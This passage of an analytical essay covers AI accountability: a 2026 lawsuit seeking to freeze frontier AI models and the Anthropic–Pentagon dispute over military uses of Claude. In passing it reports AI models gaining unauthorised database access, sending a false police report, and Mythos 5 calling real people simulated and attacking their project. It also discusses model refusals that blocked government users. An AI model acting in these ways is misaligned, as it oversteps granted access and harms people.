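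Trusted reviewers with full access can do more. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* argues that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally see everything about an algorithm, since publication can expose private data and help people game the system. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues against leaving accountability to experts and for giving the public direct rights to information. American public-records law does not directly cover private suppliers. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, people sent NASA dozens of records requests, but the records held by its main shuttle contractor were off limits. The companies' own records of the cryptographic weaknesses are likewise out of reach.

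Delayed disclosure and trusted review can together satisfy the publicity requirement, which Lazar already allows officials to meet partly through elected representatives in a secure setting. In the meantime, people need to know that a secret exists, who is keeping it, under what rule, and when someone will review it. The December announcements revealed that there was a secret and who was keeping it, but they gave no date for disclosure and named no outside body that could overrule the companies and the government.

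Some of this would be easy to fix. A legislative committee could appoint cryptographers with no ties to either company, including known critics, and publish their conclusions and any dissent. If the attacks are practical, the reviewers could create new keys and watch the companies recover them without revealing their method. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their dated records today, using a fingerprinting method that their discovery has not weakened, and release the records later. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered the records in the meantime, and look for evidence that the companies had reported the weaknesses as "promptly" as they say.

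### Taking developers to court

People who have no regulator to appeal to can sometimes sue. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, describes frontier systems as "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argues that the companies therefore cannot protect the public from them.

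That inference is weak, because people can often contain or stop a system they cannot explain. The plaintiffs' argument that control has already failed is stronger. They cite models that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

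The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days from service to respond, so no answer was due before mid-December.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles before a judge considers how dangerous AI is. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can qualify by diverting resources to counter a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits. The complaint also calls the development of superintelligence unlawful. To win on that claim, they must identify another law that it breaks, and the proposed federal ban is still a bill. California judges may also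 refuse an injunction that would require them to set complex economic policy.

That reluctance is well founded, because a freeze would affect hospitals, researchers and millions of users who are not parties to the case, and a judge has no more authority than a developer to decide how much risk they should accept. But a judge can make the companies explain themselves. If the suit survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Federal investigators have already used subpoenas for similar purposes, but a trial would make much of the evidence public, except for whatever the companies persuaded the judge to seal.

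## A case judged step by step: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

The legislature behind the Model Licensing Office settled in advance who would decide and how much risk was acceptable, but real institutions often have to act with neither question settled. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over what the armed forces could do with Claude. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute, with opposite results. The lawsuits also made public many normally private emails and memoranda.

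### From a contract to a blacklist

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could by itself identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the weapon.

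That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

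Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

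Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in March and struck them down on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

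| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, because the law targets covert sabotage and not open disagreement about a contract | No, because Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, whatever its reasons |
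| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | A violation of Anthropic's rights | No violation, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | The government may not enforce the designation or the wider ban | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them |

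Both rulings can stand because the laws define a risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month.

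The US government also placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Neither ruling concerned these controls, and they need a separate justification. Distrust of a supplier may be a good reason for the government to buy elsewhere, but it does not by itself justify stopping foreigners from buying.

### A claim about knowledge and a claim about authority

Anthropic made two kinds of objection in its dispute with the Pentagon, and commentary often confuses them. One was that the technology was not reliable enough for certain uses, and the other was that some uses would be wrong even if it were. Testing can help resolve only the first kind. If an engineer tells an army that a bridge will not carry its tanks, the army can test the bridge. But if the engineer would keep the tanks off even a sound bridge because they disapprove of the war, no test will settle the argument.

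Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of what it knew about its models. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. He wrote in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". On surveillance, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A better model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but probably strengthen the objection to surveillance, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can watch more people.

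The Pentagon's main claim was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had not called Claude unsafe. The two sides hardly disagreed about the model at the February meeting, where he praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable".

Michael's memorandum also claimed that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two of the appeal judges raised a similar concern at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This concern supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons at least as well as the Pentagon's position on suppliers.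 If nobody can predict what Claude will do, there is little reason to expect a rival's model to be predictable enough to choose targets alone.

In the California case, the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Trust matters here because a buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to depend on its maker. But distrust is a better reason for the government to change suppliers than to tell unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

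### What each side knew

Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and where its own tests had gone wrong. Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers ran their own tests on each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, so the Pentagon did not have to rely entirely on the company's word.

Anthropic knew very little about the setting in which the military used Claude. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two limits were therefore only promises by the customer, and if the military had broken one, Anthropic might never have found out. The company's executives once asked a contractor about an operation abroad, and press reports in the court record connect the question with the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Bot Mutiny notes that Michael cited the question as a reason to doubt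 that the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions. That narrower worry has some basis. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

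The Pentagon's testers could easily find an open refusal by giving the model the task. A refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances could escape thousands of tests, as other rare failures do. But the same is true of every developer's models, including whichever replace Claude.

The war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban, shows how divided knowledge of AI's military use is. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

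Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

More than one of these accounts could be true. For example, a model might summarise an old file accurately, and an officer in a hurry might approve the target without checking the date. To find out, investigators would need the intelligence file, Maven's logs, the names of the people who approved the strike and the time they spent on it. If Claude was involved, they would also need the exact version to rerun it with up-to-date intelligence and see whether its output changed. Anthropic could help interpret the results, but only the government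 could release most of the records. Until someone examines these records together, the evidence does not show whether Claude contributed to the deaths.

### What standard fits the uses in dispute

Letting a machine choose whom to kill calls for all four standards of understanding. Requiring an explanation would by itself rule out such weapons for now, but even someone who waived that requirement would want strong evidence that the weapons are reliable.

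Suppose testers gave a model 3,000 realistic targeting decisions and it made no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 1,000 targets a day, that could mean one wrong target every day. To lower that limit to one wrong target in a hundred days, testers would need 300,000 tests without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble a real war, including the enemy's attempts to deceive the model.

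Anthropic's judgement about autonomous weapons therefore seems sound, even though Judge Lin's account of the emails gives Anthropic's reasons without any error rates. A later incident also supports it. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked their software project. This happened after Anthropic's February decision and involved a different model in a different setting, so it could not have justified that decision, but a similar error in an autonomous weapon would be disastrous.

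Keeping a human in charge of the final decision adds corrective control only if the human has time to exercise it. If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes for each, which is enough to check the date on an image but perhaps not to find out what the building is now used for. These figures are only illustrative, because the military may have vetted many of the targets earlier. Still, the claim that "a human decides" is incomplete unless it specifies how much time and information the human had.

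Mass surveillance needs a different test, because the people it harms may never notice. Someone whom a model wrongly flags as a threat cannot appeal if they don't know they were flagged. Corrective control would have to come from judges or legislators who can inspect the system on the public's behalf, including its error rates and the factors that led it to flag people. Even if the system made no errors, a government might still be wrong to watch its citizens that closely, since people who fear surveillance may stop criticising the officials they are supposed to hold to account.

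### Whether anyone else could check the evidence

The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He finished the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed no such measures in his six letters to congressional committees.

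Judge Lin found the decision arbitrary under the rule from *State Farm*. She could see that the stated reasons kept changing without knowing how Claude works. The government's other conduct also counted against it. While defending the designation, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had begun deploying, according to news reports.

The appeals court was far more deferential about the other designation. It held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to spend time and money examining every contractor's use of Claude. One argument for this is that excluding a supplier is usually easier to reverse than a failure in battle, so an institution can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But this approach lets an agency cite its uncertainty without first trying to reduce it. The Pentagon already had the means to test Claude,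 and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier.

Anthropic's evidence was easier to check in some respects. The Pentagon could run its own tests of the company's claim that Claude was unreliable, and the government did not rebut Anthropic's sworn account of what the company could do to a deployed model. The public could check much less. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from a court file, which would not exist if Anthropic had accepted the terms or quietly walked away. Vincent reports that the Pentagon is now deploying frontier models tuned for military use, and the public has no similar court file on those models.

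### Who authorised them

Voters elected the President, who appoints the Secretary of War, and both act under laws that Congress wrote. This gives the Pentagon an authority over military decisions that no company has. The same laws also limit that authority, and the government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He exercised power without authority when he gave that order, even if he was right about the contract.

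Anthropic's 26 October filing to go public shows who controls the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) explains the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The co-founders lose that vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

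The trustees own no stock, which may make them more willing to turn down a profitable contract, but it does not make them answerable to the people whom a military AI system might watch or kill. Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give anyone authority over others, and this applies to Anthropic's greater knowledge of Claude. Anthropic therefore has no public authority to set the rules of war or surveillance.

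Anthropic does not need authority to govern in order to decline a sale. A printer who refuses to produce a party's leaflets is not governing the party, so long as there are other printers. The filing matters more to anyone who relies on Anthropic's limits, because the founders could probably relax them, and the trust's powers can change by amendment. The limits are a weak protection for citizens if they last only while a few people believe in them, however sincere those people are.

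### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected government must decide how the armed forces use their tools. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeal, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical systems that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The argument is strongest in an emergency. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, an executive with no view of the battlefield could have delayed a decision that soldiers' lives depended on.

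That is an excellent reason to reject such a contract, but it does not show that "all lawful uses" is a sufficient limit. Law can lag behind technology, as Anthropic said about surveillance, and the executive is often the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes in secret. Citizens who trust this President to make that judgement may not trust the next one to make it.

The opposing reading starts from freedom of contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a customer can reject a supplier's terms and a supplier can refuse a customer's demands, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the refusal. Judge Lin took much the same view and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic expected the penalties to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, warned that the next supplier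 would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The right to refuse is weaker when there is only one possible supplier, because a refusal then works much like a veto. Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. People who side with Anthropic should also ask whether they would defend a company that refused to supply the military until it relaxed its rules for protecting civilians. That company would be exercising the same right, though Anthropic's supporters would probably like the result much less.

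Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think legislatures should set the limits because nobody should assume that either side will act in the public interest. The dispute supports their view, since Anthropic's terms bound only its customers and the Pentagon could escape them by changing suppliers. A statute on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind every agency and supplier, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Legislators could also demand the evidence that each side holds separately, in closed session where necessary. But legislation takes time, and somebody has to decide what the military may do with its present models in the meantime. A legislature might also permit the surveillance that Anthropic objects to. The company could still decline to take part, but it could no longer say that the public's representatives had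 not considered the matter.

Some conclusions do not depend on any theory of legitimacy. The court record supports Anthropic's statement that it could not switch off a deployed model. Hegseth's ban on all business with the company went beyond his powers. The government has not shown that Claude is more dangerous than its rivals. Present evidence is far too weak to justify letting any model choose human targets on its own.

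Other judgements depend on which theory of legitimacy is used. The designation that the appeals court upheld is still defective under Lazar's publicity requirement, because the public could not rely on the reasons the government gave. Someone who thinks legal authority is enough to make an elected government's decision legitimate would call the designation legitimate, though perhaps unwise. Brennan's competence principle counts against the Pentagon for failing to consider milder measures, and would also count against Anthropic if it tried to rule on particular military operations. Raz would ask whether people do better by following the Pentagon's judgement than their own. That is hard to answer while the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab.

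Peter's account fits the two claims most closely, because it assigns them to different people. Independent testers with access to both the model and the military's records should settle whether Claude is reliable enough for a given task. Institutions accountable to citizens should decide whether the government may use a reliable model to watch those citizens.
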